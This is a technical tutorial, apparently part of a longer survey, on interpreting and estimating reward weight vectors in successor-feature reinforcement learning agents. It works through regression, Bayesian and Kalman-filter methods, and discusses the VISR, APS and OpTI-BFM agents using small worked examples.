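Feature names can also become outdated. The agent in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) keeps adapting its features as the environment changes, so someone reading its w has to name the features again after each change.

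### Comparing sizes

Suppose the designer of the agent at the fork counts coins in hundredths. Picking up a coin now adds 100 to the coin feature, so the weight that gives the same reward is 0.01 instead of 1. The successor feature for going right rises from 0.81 to 81. The contribution is still 0.81 and the agent makes the same choices, but anyone who compares 0.01 with the berry's weight of 1 will think coins hardly matter.

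Standardizing the weights keeps them from depending on the units of their features. Each weight is multiplied by the standard deviation of its feature over a stated set of transitions. If the agent picks up a coin on 10% of transitions, the standard deviation is 0.3 when the feature counts whole coins and 30 when it counts hundredths, but the standardized weight is 0.3 either way. Standardized weights still depend on how common an event is. If scratches occur on 2% of transitions, their standardized weight is −0.14, even though one scratch lowers the reward by as much as one coin raises it. A small standardized weight can therefore mean that an event is rare rather than unimportant.

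Contributions are also independent of units, and they reflect what the agent expects to happen, so two equal weights can produce very different contributions even when all features have the same scale. In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026), each feature is a pattern over the agent's situations that, on average, keeps its shape from one step to the next and is only multiplied by some factor λ. Its successor feature is then the feature divided by 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.9, this multiplies a feature with λ = 0.9 by about 5.3 and leaves one with λ = 0 unchanged.

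But a large contribution doesn't necessarily affect the choice. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, a feature that is always 1 and has a weight of 1 adds 10 to the value of every action, so it makes no difference to which one is best. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, make the same point about agents that learn a separate value for each part of the reward. They measure a part's influence by how much the agent's decision would shift without it. In a simulated two-legged walker, the reward for moving forward had the most influence most of the time, but the penalty for falling had the most when the walker was about to fall into a pit, even though the weights stayed the same.

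Subtracting two actions' contributions feature by feature explains the choice between them. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for a video game with separate rewards for a gopher and for the ground. Compared with moving left while firing, moving left is better by 0.396 on the gopher part and worse by 0.047 on the ground part, so the gopher part explains the choice. At the fork, going right instead of left loses 1 for the berry, gains 0.81 for the coin and gains 1 for avoiding the scratch. Avoiding the scratch is therefore the biggest reason to go right, even though all of the value of going right comes from the coin.

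Signs can also reveal mistakes. MacGlashan and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, with a penalty for crashing. The penalty's contribution can never be positive, but the agent's predictions of it drifted back and forth across zero. If a contribution has an impossible sign and the weight is right, the error is in ψ.

### Mixed features

Changing a feature's units rescales only that feature's weight, but mixing features can change which weights are zero and which are negative. Suppose a network's features for the fork are (berry + scratch, coin, berry − scratch). The weights that give the same rewards as before are (0, 1, 1), since 1 × coin + 1 × (berry − scratch) is the original reward. The new vector has no negative entry, although each scratch still lowers the reward by 1. For going left, the berry used to contribute 1 and the scratch −1, but now all three features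 contribute 0.

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, explains that the action values and policies depend only on which rewards the features can express as weighted sums. If an invertible matrix A turns the features into φ′ = Aφ, the weights become w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and every action value stays the same, so the agent behaves exactly as before.

Learned features are often mixtures of the intended ones. This is well studied for Laplacian features, which describe each state by its place in the network of possible moves. Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023), in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, show that common ways of learning these features produce arbitrary rotations of them. Their method removes the rotations, so that each axis has a fixed meaning. The sign of each feature is still arbitrary, as *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning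 with Generalized Graph Drawing* (2021) notes, so a weight that is positive in one run may be negative in the next. The penalty that Jajoo and colleagues use to prevent collapse doesn't help with naming either, because rotating the features doesn't change the penalty.

Mixing the features never changes the reward that φ·w gives to an event. In the mixed features, a transition with only a scratch is (1, 0, −1). Its dot product with the weights (0, 1, 1) is −1, which is the original scratch weight. A reader can find an event's reward without naming any features by comparing two transitions that differ only in that event, and subtracting φ·w for the one without it from φ·w for the one with it. For the two-joint arm, this means plotting φ·w against speed instead of plotting each feature. The method needs a reliable w, which is hard to estimate if berries and scratches nearly always occur together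 in the data.

### A reporting format

A report on w should first state which agent was read and when, where the features came from, whether the agent rescales w, and how large the reward residual is. For the fork, the report could begin "Agent at the fork, first step; hand-written features; w not rescaled; γ = 0.9; residual 0." A table with one row per feature follows. The standardized weights here assume that berries occur on 20% of transitions, coins on 10% and scratches on 2%.

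| Feature (unit) | Weight | Standardized weight | Contribution, left | Contribution, right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berry (1 per berry picked up) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Coin (1 per coin picked up) | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Scratch (1 per scratch) | −1 | −0.14 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A chart can also present the contributions to readers new to the subject. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) draws one bar per type of reward for each action.

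If a network learned the features, the raw weights belong in an appendix. The main table should list named events, such as "scratch, everything else equal", with the difference each one makes to φ·w. It should also identify the reference states and training run the numbers come from.

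## Estimating the vector from observed rewards

If nobody has stored w, or the stored vector looks doubtful, a reader can estimate it from transitions whose features and rewards are both known. Researchers call this task inference. It is a regression problem: find the weights that bring φ·w as close as possible to the rewards. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect pairs, each made up of one transition's feature vector and its reward.
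2. Fit w to the pairs.
3. Compare φ·w with the reward on pairs left out of the fit.
4. Report how uncertain the weights are, including combinations of weights.

The estimated vector describes the task's rewards, as far as the data determine them. An agent that fits its own w to other data may act on a different vector. Anyone who wants the agent's vector should use the same feature-reward pairs and fitting method as the agent.

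### Collecting the pairs

The rewards can come from watching the agent or from a formula that gives the reward of any recorded state. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice for behaviour foundation models, which are agents trained without rewards to have a policy for every task vector. Researchers take about 50,000 states from the training data and label each with its reward. Labelling is easy in a simulator but laborious if someone has to judge from an image whether the agent succeeded. Far fewer labels can be enough if the agent chooses which states to visit.

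Some logs contain only the total reward of each episode. One can regress these totals on the successor features, but Rupf and colleagues prove that single transitions give estimates that are at least as precise.

Errors in the features do more damage than errors in the rewards, because random noise in the rewards averages out as data accumulate, while noise in the features pulls the estimated weights towards zero however much data there is. Suppose the agent picks up a coin on 10% of transitions and each coin is worth 1, but the coin detector adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimated coin weight then settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 0.53. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) reports a related failure in a simulated walking robot, where the agent misidentified the task when the part of it that infers the task received noisy observations.

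### Least squares and ridge regression

Least squares picks the w that minimizes the sum of squared differences between Φw and r, where Φ is the table with one row of features φ per transition and r is the list of rewards.

1. The quantity to minimize is Σ(rᵢ − φᵢ·w)².
2. At the minimum, its slope with respect to every weight is zero, so Σφᵢ(rᵢ − φᵢ·w) = 0.
3. Moving the terms with w to one side gives (ΦᵀΦ)w = Φᵀr.
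4. If ΦᵀΦ has an inverse, w = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr.

If some w reproduces the reward exactly, this formula returns it. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) states that the policy for that w is optimal if the agent has learned its successor features and policies perfectly. If no w reproduces the reward exactly, the formula gives the best linear approximation, which *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends using instead.

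The inverse in step 4 doesn't always exist. Suppose the agent from the fork has visited ten thorny bushes and picked up ten coins. Each bush gives it a berry and a scratch, so the features are (1, 0, 1) and the reward is 0. Each coin has features (0, 1, 0) and reward 1. The sums are

ΦᵀΦ = [10, 0, 10; 0, 10, 0; 10, 0, 10] and Φᵀr = (0, 10, 0),

with semicolons between the rows of the matrix. Its first and third rows are the same, so it has no inverse. Every vector of the form (a, 1, −a) fits the data perfectly. The true vector (1, 1, −1) is one of them, but so are (0, 1, 0) and (−5, 1, 5).

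Ridge regression settles on a single answer by adding a penalty λ times the squared length of w. The solution becomes

w = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀr,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse now always exists. With λ = 1, the coin weight is 10/11, or 0.91, and the berry and scratch weights are both 0. The estimate is (0, 0.91, 0).

The zero weights on berries and scratches come from the penalty, which favors the shortest vector among those that fit about equally well, so they are not evidence that the task ignores berries and scratches. If a thorny bush had been worth 0.6, ridge regression would have split the reward evenly, giving berries and scratches a weight of 0.29 each. The task would then seem to reward scratches, even though the true weights might be 1 for berries and −0.4 for scratches.

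The effect of the penalty also depends on the features' units. If the coin feature counts hundredths of a coin, its weight is about 0.01, which the penalty barely shrinks, and φ·w for a coin is 1.00 instead of 0.91. It is therefore better to standardize the features before fitting and convert the weights back afterwards.

### Updating the weights step by step

An agent that learns w while it acts, like the four-room agent of Barreto and colleagues, usually makes a small correction after each transition:

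w ← w + α(r − φ·w)φ

The step size α is a small positive number. The expression in brackets is the reward residual. Because the residual is multiplied by φ, the update changes only the weights of features that were present.

If the weights start at zero and α = 0.1, the first coin raises the coin weight to 0.1, the second to 0.19 and the tenth to 0.65. The bushes don't change the weights, because the predicted reward of 0 is already correct.

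If the weights start at random values, the fitted weights can still depend on those values. Every bush changes the berry and scratch weights by the same amount, so their difference never changes. An agent that starts with a berry weight of 0.3 and a scratch weight of 0.1 ends up, after many bushes, with 0.1 and −0.1. The signs happen to be right, but they come from the random start. Fitting w again from several starting points reveals this dependence, because the affected weights differ from run to run.

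The step size also has to suit the scale of the features. With α = 0.1 and coins counted in hundredths, the update after collecting one coin multiplies the error by −999, and the weights diverge.

### What the residual shows

The ridge estimate of (0, 0.91, 0) fits the data well, reproducing the reward of a bush exactly and missing that of a coin by 0.09. Testing on held-out transitions would not reveal that the berry and scratch weights are wrong, because those transitions are also thorny bushes and coins. As λ shrinks, the estimate approaches (0, 1, 0) and the residual approaches zero, but those two weights are still wrong. A small residual supports the estimate only for combinations of features that occur in the test data. A berry without a scratch would have a residual of 1.

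For this reason, the held-out data should include the situations the agent will meet next. It also helps to hold out whole episodes instead of single transitions, since neighbouring transitions are often so similar that the test is too easy.

A small average residual can hide large errors on rare rewards. If one transition in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, predicting 0 every time gives a mean squared error of only 0.001. Comparing this error with the variance of the reward, also about 0.001, shows that the fit explains none of the variance. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that least squares favours the many low-reward states and can get the few high-reward states wrong. Reporting the residual separately for high and low rewards makes these errors visible.

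Grouping transitions by their feature vectors helps to distinguish the possible causes of a large residual. Where all the features are zero, φ·w is zero for every w. If the average reward on these transitions is −0.1, the task probably penalizes each step and no feature records it. If transitions with the same features earn different rewards, either the reward is noisy or a feature is missing, as with the blue box in the example from Bagot and colleagues.

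### Non-linear rewards

A consistent residual for each feature vector suggests that the reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. Suppose a clean berry is worth 1 and a scratch −1, but a scratch also spoils the berry, so the two together are worth −1 instead of 0. With ten transitions each for a berry alone, a scratch alone, and both together, least squares gives a berry weight of 0.67 and a scratch weight of −1.33.

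| Event | Reward | φ·w | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean berry | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Scratch alone | −1 | −1.33 | 0.33 |
| Berry with scratch | −1 | −0.67 | −0.33 |

The residual is positive when the events occur separately and negative when they occur together. More data of the same kind won't shrink it. Adding a fourth feature, "berry with scratch", removes it, and the weights become 1 for a berry, −1 for a scratch and −1 for the combination. The agent must also learn a successor feature for the new entry before it can use the weight.

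In *Successor Feature Representations*, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021) measured how much such misfits affect an agent. Their agents moved through four rooms and collected orange or blue boxes and triangles. The features recorded each object's colour and shape, and whether the agent had reached the goal. In the non-linear tasks, each combination of colour and shape had its own random reward, so an orange box might be worth 0.23 and a blue box 0.76.

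The researchers compared two agents. One used successor features and received the best linear fit to the reward. The other predicted how often each whole feature vector would occur, so it could handle any reward based on the features. The two performed about equally well when the linear fit had an average error of 0.125. When the average error was 1.625, the successor-feature agent collected less than half as much reward as the other agent.

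(These features also have the berry-and-scratch problem. Every object has one colour and one shape, so adding 1 to both colour weights and subtracting 1 from both shape weights changes no reward. Someone reading the weights can compare orange with blue but not orange with box.)

In a second experiment, an agent drove around a plane with three markers. Its features were its distances to the markers, and the reward was highest at one or two preferred distances from each. A single weight on a distance can only favour being closer or further away, so it cannot represent a preferred distance. The successor-feature agent did worse than an ordinary value learner that started from scratch. Plotting the residual against each distance would reveal the cause, because the residual would be high around the preferred distances and low elsewhere.

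The bound on the GPI agent's shortfall includes a term for this misfit, which Reinke and Alameda-Pineda give as 2/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between the reward and its linear approximation. For the spoiled berry, with γ = 0.9, the term is 20 × 0.33, or about 6.7. Like the rest of the bound, this term is very loose, but it depends on the largest residual, so a report should give the largest residual as well as the average.

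### Bayesian regression

The residual could not reveal that the berry and scratch weights were guesses. Bayesian regression can, because it produces a probability distribution over weight vectors instead of a single one. Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Successor Uncertainties*, used it to help an agent explore. Their model makes two assumptions:

- Before any data, each weight is normally distributed around 0 with variance θ, independently of the others.
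- Each reward equals φ·w plus normally distributed noise with variance β.

After the data, w has a normal distribution (the posterior) with covariance matrix Σ and mean μ:

Σ = (I/θ + ΦᵀΦ/β)⁻¹

μ = ΣΦᵀr/β

The posterior mean is the ridge estimate with λ = β/θ, so the penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that the weights are small. The covariance matrix shows how far the data have replaced that belief.

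With θ = β = 1, after ten bushes and ten coins, the coin weight has a variance of 1/11 (standard deviation 0.30). The berry and scratch weights each have a variance of 11/21 (standard deviation 0.72), and their covariance is −10/21. Their sum has a variance of 2/21, so the data determine it fairly well. Their difference has a variance of 11/21 + 11/21 + 20/21 = 2, the same as before the agent saw any data.

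Assuming less noise would not change the posterior variance of 2 for the difference, because no observed transition provides information about the difference. The variance does depend on the prior, and would be 200 with θ = 100. The ratio of posterior to prior variance is more informative, at 1 for the difference and about 0.05 for the sum.

When there are too many features to guess which combination of weights to check, the eigenvectors of ΦᵀΦ can be used. These are the directions in which the data vary independently. In the example, the eigenvalue is 20 for berry plus scratch, 10 for coin and 0 for berry minus scratch. The data can't determine a combination whose eigenvalue is near zero, and any such combination belongs in the report. Rupf and colleagues use the same matrix to draw an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true vector with high probability. With λ = 1, the ellipsoid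 in the example is about 4.6 times as long in the berry minus scratch direction as in the berry plus scratch direction.

The uncertainty in w carries over to the action values. For given successor features ψ, the value ψ·w has mean ψ·μ and variance ψᵀΣψ. Going left at the fork leads to a berry and a scratch together, so its value is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.31. Going right is worth 0.81 × 0.91, or 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Given both uncertainties, the probability that left is the better choice is about 3%. The better choice at this fork is therefore fairly certain even though the separate weights of berries and scratches are unknown, but their contributions in a readout would still be meaningless.

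These variances can be too small for two reasons. First, the formula for Σ contains the features but not the rewards, so the variances shrink as data accumulate even if the linear model is wrong. In the spoiled-berry example, 10,000 transitions of each kind would give a berry weight of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.008, although a clean berry is worth 1. The residual check is therefore necessary alongside the posterior. Second, the formula for the values treats ψ as exact. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate the uncertainty in values because it uses a single estimate of how the environment behaves.

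Their agent also holds two versions of w. Its network learns one as output weights, by reducing errors in both the rewards and the action values, and the agent uses these weights to compute the average action value. A Bayesian regression gives the other, but the agent uses the regression only for uncertainty. Anyone reading w from this agent should take the network's weights and check that the regression on the same data gives a similar mean.

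### Adding clean berries

A transition with a berry but no scratch, or the reverse, resolves the ambiguity. Suppose the agent finds one berry without getting scratched, with features (1, 0, 0) and reward 1. The berry and scratch part of ΦᵀΦ + I becomes [12, 10; 10, 11], and the matching part of Φᵀr becomes (1, 0). The determinant is 12 × 11 − 10 × 10 = 32, so the berry weight is 11/32 and the scratch weight is −10/32.

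| Data | Berry | Coin | Scratch | Variance of berry minus scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ten bushes, ten coins | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 2 |
| The same and one clean berry | 0.34 | 0.91 | −0.31 | 1.34 |
| The same and ten clean berries | 0.84 | 0.91 | −0.76 | 0.40 |
| Truth | 1 | 1 | −1 | |

The scratch weight moves even though the new transition has no scratch in it. Earlier rewards at the bushes showed that a berry and a scratch add up to about 0, so evidence that berries are good is also evidence that scratches are bad. The step-by-step update does not use this connection at first. With α = 0.1 and weights of zero, one berry without a scratch raises the berry weight to 0.1 and leaves the scratch weight at 0. The scratch weight falls only when the agent meets another bush or replays an old one.

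These estimates affect what the agent does. For example, a second fork might have a clean berry immediately on the left and a coin on the third step to the right. The true values are 1 and 0.81, so the agent should take the berry. After seeing one clean berry, it estimates 0.34 for the berry and 0.74 for the coin, so it goes right. It switches to going left after the sixth clean berry, and after ten its estimates are 0.84 and 0.74. An agent that had seen only thorny bushes and coins would choose correctly at the original fork but wrongly at this one.

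Forward-backward agents, a type of behaviour foundation model, skip the matrix inverse. They learn a network F that plays the role of ψ and a network B that describes states, and they set their conditioning vector z to the average of the reward times B. Touati and colleagues show that F gives the successor features of a rescaled B, which is B multiplied by the inverse of the average BBᵀ. The entries of z are weights on those rescaled features, so multiplying z by the raw output of B gives the right rewards only if the average BBᵀ is close to the identity matrix, which training encourages.

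The same shortcut fails on ordinary features. For the ten bushes, ten coins and ten clean berries, averaging reward times features gives (0.33, 0.33, 0), whereas least squares gives (1, 1, −1). The average has a scratch entry of 0 because every transition with a scratch had a reward of 0.

### An early large-scale test on Atari games

In the examples so far, somebody chose the features. *Variational intrinsic successor features* (VISR), the method introduced in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, was an early attempt to learn features without any rewards and then find w by regression. Its training without rewards repeats a short cycle:

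1. Draw a random vector w of length 1 and let the agent follow the policy for it.
2. Have a network guess w from the states the agent reaches. The network outputs a feature vector φ(s) of length 1 for each state, and the closer φ(s) points to w, the more probable it considers that w.
3. Adjust the network to make φ(s) point more closely to the w that led there.
4. Use φ(s)·w as the agent's reward, so that it learns to reach states that reveal which w it was given.

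After training, the features separate states that the agent can reach on purpose. The reward in training is already φ(s)·w, so w can later describe a real task, although its entries have no names.

The researchers tested VISR on 57 Atari games, with vectors of five numbers. The agent first played each game for 250 million steps without seeing the score. It then played 50 episodes or 100,000 steps, whichever came first, with a random vector in each episode and the rewards visible. From these data, the researchers inferred one vector by keeping the random vector whose episode had the highest return, and another by running a regression on all the transitions. The agent then played 30 episodes with each of these vectors.

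On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance, regression reached a mean score of 109.16, against 63.57 for the best random vector. The medians were 8.99 and 3.45. According to the paper's text, regression did better in 41 games and tied in one, but according to a figure caption, it did better in all but two. Either way, regression made better use of the same data, presumably because it learns from every transition, while the search uses only the total reward from each episode.

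A few games with very high scores raise the mean well above the median. In a typical game the agent stayed far below human level, though it reached that level in 12 games. The scores also depended on using learned features, since regression with random features gave a mean of 40.01 and a median of 3.60.

These scores give little evidence of whether the five numbers were readable. The researchers point out that game rewards are not guaranteed to be linear in the learned features, and a vector can lead to good play even when φ·w reproduces the rewards badly.

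### Active Pretraining with Successor Features

VISR explores poorly because an agent can make its vector easy to guess without going far. *APS: Active Pretraining with Successor Features* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) adds a second reward during training, which is larger when a state's features are farther from their nearest neighbours among other recent states. This encourages the agent to visit new places.

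At test time, APS collects 10 episodes or 40,000 steps with random vectors, finds w by regression, and then trains the networks for another 60,000 steps with that w. On 26 Atari games, it reached a mean score of 99.04 and a median of 58.80. Without the extra training, the scores were 81.41 and 49.18. VISR with the same extra training reached 68.95 and 31.87.

The improvement is clearer in the median than in the mean. The original VISR paper reports a mean of 111.23 on the same 26 games, which is higher than that of APS, but a median of only 6.59.

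The further training adapts the networks to the actual game rewards but keeps w as the inferred task vector, so ψ·w can come to include rewards that φ·w misses. The entries of ψ may then no longer be discounted sums of φ, in which case the features' contributions to ψ·w lose their usual meaning. Someone reading such an agent should compare ψ with feature counts from actual episodes.

### What later work changed

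Later researchers kept the regression but mostly replaced the features and the way of gathering data. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) reimplemented APS and seven other methods with the same learning algorithm and tested them on 12 tasks with simulated robots. All the agents trained first without rewards and then for 100,000 steps with them. None solved the benchmark. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Unsupervised Pre-training with Successor Features* (2024) attributed part of APS's problems to its use of one combined reward for exploration and exploitation. It assigned the two rewards to separate agents and got better results than APS.

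Touati and colleagues trained every agent on the same recorded data so that differences in exploration would not affect the comparison. They compared ten kinds of features for successor-feature agents, including those of APS, and found w by regression. The APS features gave inconsistent results, while Laplacian features did well. Forward-backward agents did best, reaching 85% of the performance of agents trained directly on the task rewards when the recorded data were good.

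One objection to calling APS's training reward-free is that the agent still received a signal when an episode ended, and in some environments that signal is closely related to the task. In a game that ends when the player dies, for example, an agent can learn to stay alive without seeing the score. VISR also used this signal, and its developers tested an agent that received a small constant reward for every step it survived. That agent reached a mean score of 41.19 on the 57 games but a median of 0.29, so survival explains high scores in some games but not the typical result.

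Current agents of this kind usually train on recorded data and then get their task vector from a set of states labelled with rewards, as in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*. Least squares is still the most common way to compute the vector, but these agents often have far more than five features. Tu and colleagues varied the number of features for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze while keeping the number of reward samples fixed. With least squares, the robot succeeded in 74.3% of attempts with 50 features, 25.3% with 200 and 9.2% with 500. Vectors that fit the rewards somewhat less accurately but separated high rewards from low ones more clearly kept success at about 80% or more. With more features, a linear function can represent more rewards, but each feature also adds a weight to estimate from the same data.

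## Keeping the estimate current when the task changes

A reward weight vector w that was once accurate may describe a task that has since ended. The agent can replace it only after detecting the change, and how long that takes depends mostly on how much the agent still relies on old rewards.

### Four rooms and 250 tasks

In Barreto and colleagues' four-room experiment, the agent learns w from scratch for each of the 250 tasks. It relearns the goal's weight each time, even though that weight is always 1.

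The successor-feature agent's average return was more than double that of a policy-reuse baseline, which earned about twice as much as an ordinary value learner. The baseline stores its old policies too, but has to try each one in the new task to see how much reward it brings. The successor-feature agent instead multiplies its stored predictions by the new w. But learning w quickly was not enough by itself. When Barreto and colleagues switched off GPI, so that the agent used only its latest set of predictions, it started ahead of the baseline but ended at about the same level.

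All the agents in this comparison received a signal whenever the task changed, so none had to detect the change. Barreto and colleagues suggest that an agent without the signal could monitor the reward residual, because φ·w stops matching the reward when the task changes. Someone reading a log can do the same. If rewards are noisy, a single large residual may be due to chance, so averaging a few helps. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the average over four berries has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a drop of 1 in the berry reward would be easy to detect.

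### Giving old rewards less weight

An agent can also adapt without deciding that the task has changed. Rupf and colleagues do this with a forgetting factor ρ between 0 and 1. At time t, they multiply the squared error on a transition from time s by ρ^(t−s), so older transitions count less unless ρ = 1. When ρ is below 1, the multipliers for all past transitions add up to about 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = 0.95 gives the agent a memory of roughly 20 transitions.

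The second fork shows the lag this is meant to shorten. The clean berry on the left is worth 1 and the coin on the right is worth 0.81. After the agent has picked 100 berries here, the berries go bad and their reward drops to 0. The agent should now go right, but it keeps going left until its estimate of the berry weight falls below 0.81.

If all data count equally, the estimate after m bad berries is 100/(100 + m), and the agent needs 24 bad berries before it switches. With 1,000 good berries in its memory, it would need 235. If each new berry reduces the weight of the earlier ones by 5%, the estimate is about 0.95^m and the agent switches after five. (The step-by-step update with a step size of 0.05 gives almost the same numbers.)

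Once the agent goes right, it stops picking berries and gets no more evidence about them. Without forgetting, the estimate stays at 0.81 for a berry that is worth nothing. The agent is making the right choice, but its readout is badly wrong. If the berries later recover, the agent will never detect the change unless something makes it go left again, however strongly it discounts old data.

### Letting uncertainty grow

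A Kalman filter handles this better because it keeps track of how long ago the agent last had evidence about each weight. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Across Tasks Using Hybrid Model-Based Successor Feature Reinforcement Learning*, apply one to reward weights. The filter stores an estimate of w and a covariance matrix Σ, as in Bayesian regression, and updates both on every transition:

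1. Add a fixed matrix Q to Σ and leave w alone. The weights may have drifted since the last step, but there is no reason to expect them to have drifted in a particular direction.
2. Compute the gain k = Σφ/(φᵀΣφ + β), where β is the variance of the reward noise.
3. Change w to w + k(r − φ·w).
4. Subtract kφᵀΣ from Σ, because the new reward has reduced the uncertainty.

With Q = 0, this is Bayesian regression done one transition at a time. With a positive Q, the gain acts as an adaptive step size. Suppose β = 1 and each transition adds 0.01 to the variance of the berry weight. If the agent picks a berry on every transition, the gain settles at about 0.095. After 100 transitions without a berry, the variance has risen from 0.095 to about 1.1, so the gain for the next berry is 0.52, and that berry moves the estimate just over half of the way to the new reward.

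| Estimator | Bad berries before the agent switches | Berry weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 100 good berries | 24 | 0.81 |
| Equal weights, 1,000 good berries | 235 | 0.81 |
| Forgetting 5% per berry | 5 | 0.77 |
| Kalman filter, berries on every transition | 3 | 0.74 |
| Kalman filter, after 100 transitions without a berry | 1 | 0.48 |

The two methods differ when a feature stops occurring. If the agent no longer encounters berries, ridge regression with forgetting gives the old berry data less and less influence while the penalty stays the same, so the berry weight shrinks towards zero without any new evidence about berries. The Kalman filter leaves the weight unchanged and increases its variance. A reader who sees only the weights could mistake the shrinking ridge weight for a change in the task, or the old Kalman weight for a current estimate. Reporting the variance,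 or at least the time since the feature last occurred, would let the reader avoid both mistakes.

Malekzadeh and colleagues also use the uncertainty to choose actions. Their agent adds a bonus to each action's value, and the bonus is larger when its estimates of that action's rewards and effects are less certain. This makes the agent more likely to choose actions it has rarely taken. The agent keeps a separate weight vector for each action, so a readout has to label each vector with its action.

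One experiment tested a change of reward by swapping the start and the goal in a simulated navigation task. The agent with the filter learned the new task faster than it would have from scratch, but so did three other agents that carried over what they had learned, including one without any estimate of uncertainty. The result is compatible with the filter helping, but it doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

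### OpTI-BFM

Behaviour foundation models usually get their task vector from a large set of labelled states. OpTI-BFM, the method that Rupf and colleagues proposed in October 2025, can start with no labels and find the vector while the agent acts. It repeats four steps:

1. Update a running estimate ŵ by ridge regression on all the features and rewards observed so far. For this, the agent only has to store the matrix V = λI + ΦᵀΦ and the vector Φᵀr.
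2. Draw an ellipsoid around ŵ that should contain the true vector. It consists of every w for which (w − ŵ)ᵀV(w − ŵ) is at most c², where c sets the size.
3. For each candidate conditioning vector z, take the successor features ψ of its policy and find the highest value that any w in the ellipsoid would give them. This is ψ·ŵ + c√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), the estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty.
4. Follow the policy of the best candidate for one step and observe the reward.

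The candidates in step 3 are 128 random vectors drawn from an ellipsoid of the same shape but twice as wide. Searching only there makes sense because the best policy for a plausible task is normally the one conditioned on that task's own vector.

The agent that has seen ten thorny bushes and ten coins shows why the bonus matters. With λ = 1 its estimate is (0, 0.91, 0), because it has never seen a berry without a scratch. It now comes to the fork with the clean berry, which is worth 1 again. If it acted on this estimate alone, it would go right every time, because it values the coin on the right at 0.74 and the berry on the left at 0. With c = 2, the bonus is 1.45 for the berry and 0.49 for the coin. The totals are 1.45 and 1.22, so it goes left and finds out that the berry is good.

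If the berry had been worthless, its total would have dropped to 1.17 and the agent would have gone right on the next visit. The agent would come back for another berry after about five more coins, because each coin reduces its uncertainty about coins and so shrinks their bonus.

A simpler variant uses Thompson sampling: the agent draws a vector at random from the normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance V⁻¹, then follows the policy for that vector. At this fork, it would go for the berry about 17% of the time. This requires no optimization, but the agent explores less deliberately.

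### The regret bound

Rupf and colleagues prove an upper bound on the method's regret, which is the total return the agent misses because it did not know the task from the start. Over n episodes with d features, the expected regret is at most of order d√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average per episode is therefore at most of order d/√n, a bound that halves each time the number of episodes quadruples.

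The proof needs four assumptions:

- The successor features are exact and every policy is optimal for its own vector.
- The reward is φ·w plus independent noise that averages zero.
- The agent finds the exact maximum in step 3, not just the best of 128 candidates.
- The lengths of w and of the feature vectors are bounded.

The guarantee also covers only a version that chooses a new z at the start of each episode. The version that chooses one on every step learned faster in the experiments but has no such guarantee.

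The first two assumptions matter most, since they rarely hold exactly in practice. If ψ is slightly wrong or the reward is not quite linear, the bound gains terms that grow at least in proportion to n. The average regret may then level off above zero.

### Episodes and labels

The experiments used three simulated robots (a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped) with four tasks each. The agent was a forward-backward model with 50 features. For comparison, the researchers gave the same agent a vector fitted to 50,000 labelled states. OpTI-BFM matched the performance of that fitted vector on all the tasks within 5 episodes, or 5,000 steps with one reward label each, which is a tenth of the usual number of labels. The Thompson sampling variant did clearly worse on the cheetah. A method that searched for a good vector using only episode returns, ignoring the linear relation between features and rewards,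 was slower.

The agent can save more labels by asking for a reward only when the label would shrink the ellipsoid enough, as measured by log(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ). After ten thorny bushes, an eleventh scores 0.09 and a clean berry scores 0.42, so an agent with a threshold of 0.2 would ask only about the berry. On the easier tasks, this variant performed as well with less than a tenth of the labels. A higher threshold requires more episodes to collect the same number of labels, so it is worth using when labels cost more than running the robot.

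To test changing rewards, Rupf and colleagues had the walker match a target speed in a single episode of 30,000 steps. The target stayed fixed for the first 10,000 steps and then gradually rose or fell. Without forgetting (ρ = 1), the agent struggled to follow it. With ρ below 1, the agent tracked it more closely, but if ρ was too small, the agent could settle on poor behaviour. This is to be expected, because an agent with ρ = 0.95 remembers the equivalent of 20 transitions, which is too few to determine 50 weights.

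### Reading an agent that is guessing

While OpTI-BFM is exploring, the vector that selects the agent's policy is a deliberate guess. At the fork with the clean berry, ŵ is (0, 0.91, 0), but the vector in the ellipsoid that makes going left look best is (1.45, 0.91, −1.32). If the agent uses this vector as its z, anyone who reads z will report that the agent wants berries more than coins and strongly dislikes scratches, but the agent has no evidence for either claim. It would have made the same guess if berries were worth −1 and scratches 1, because those weights fit the bushes and coins equally well.

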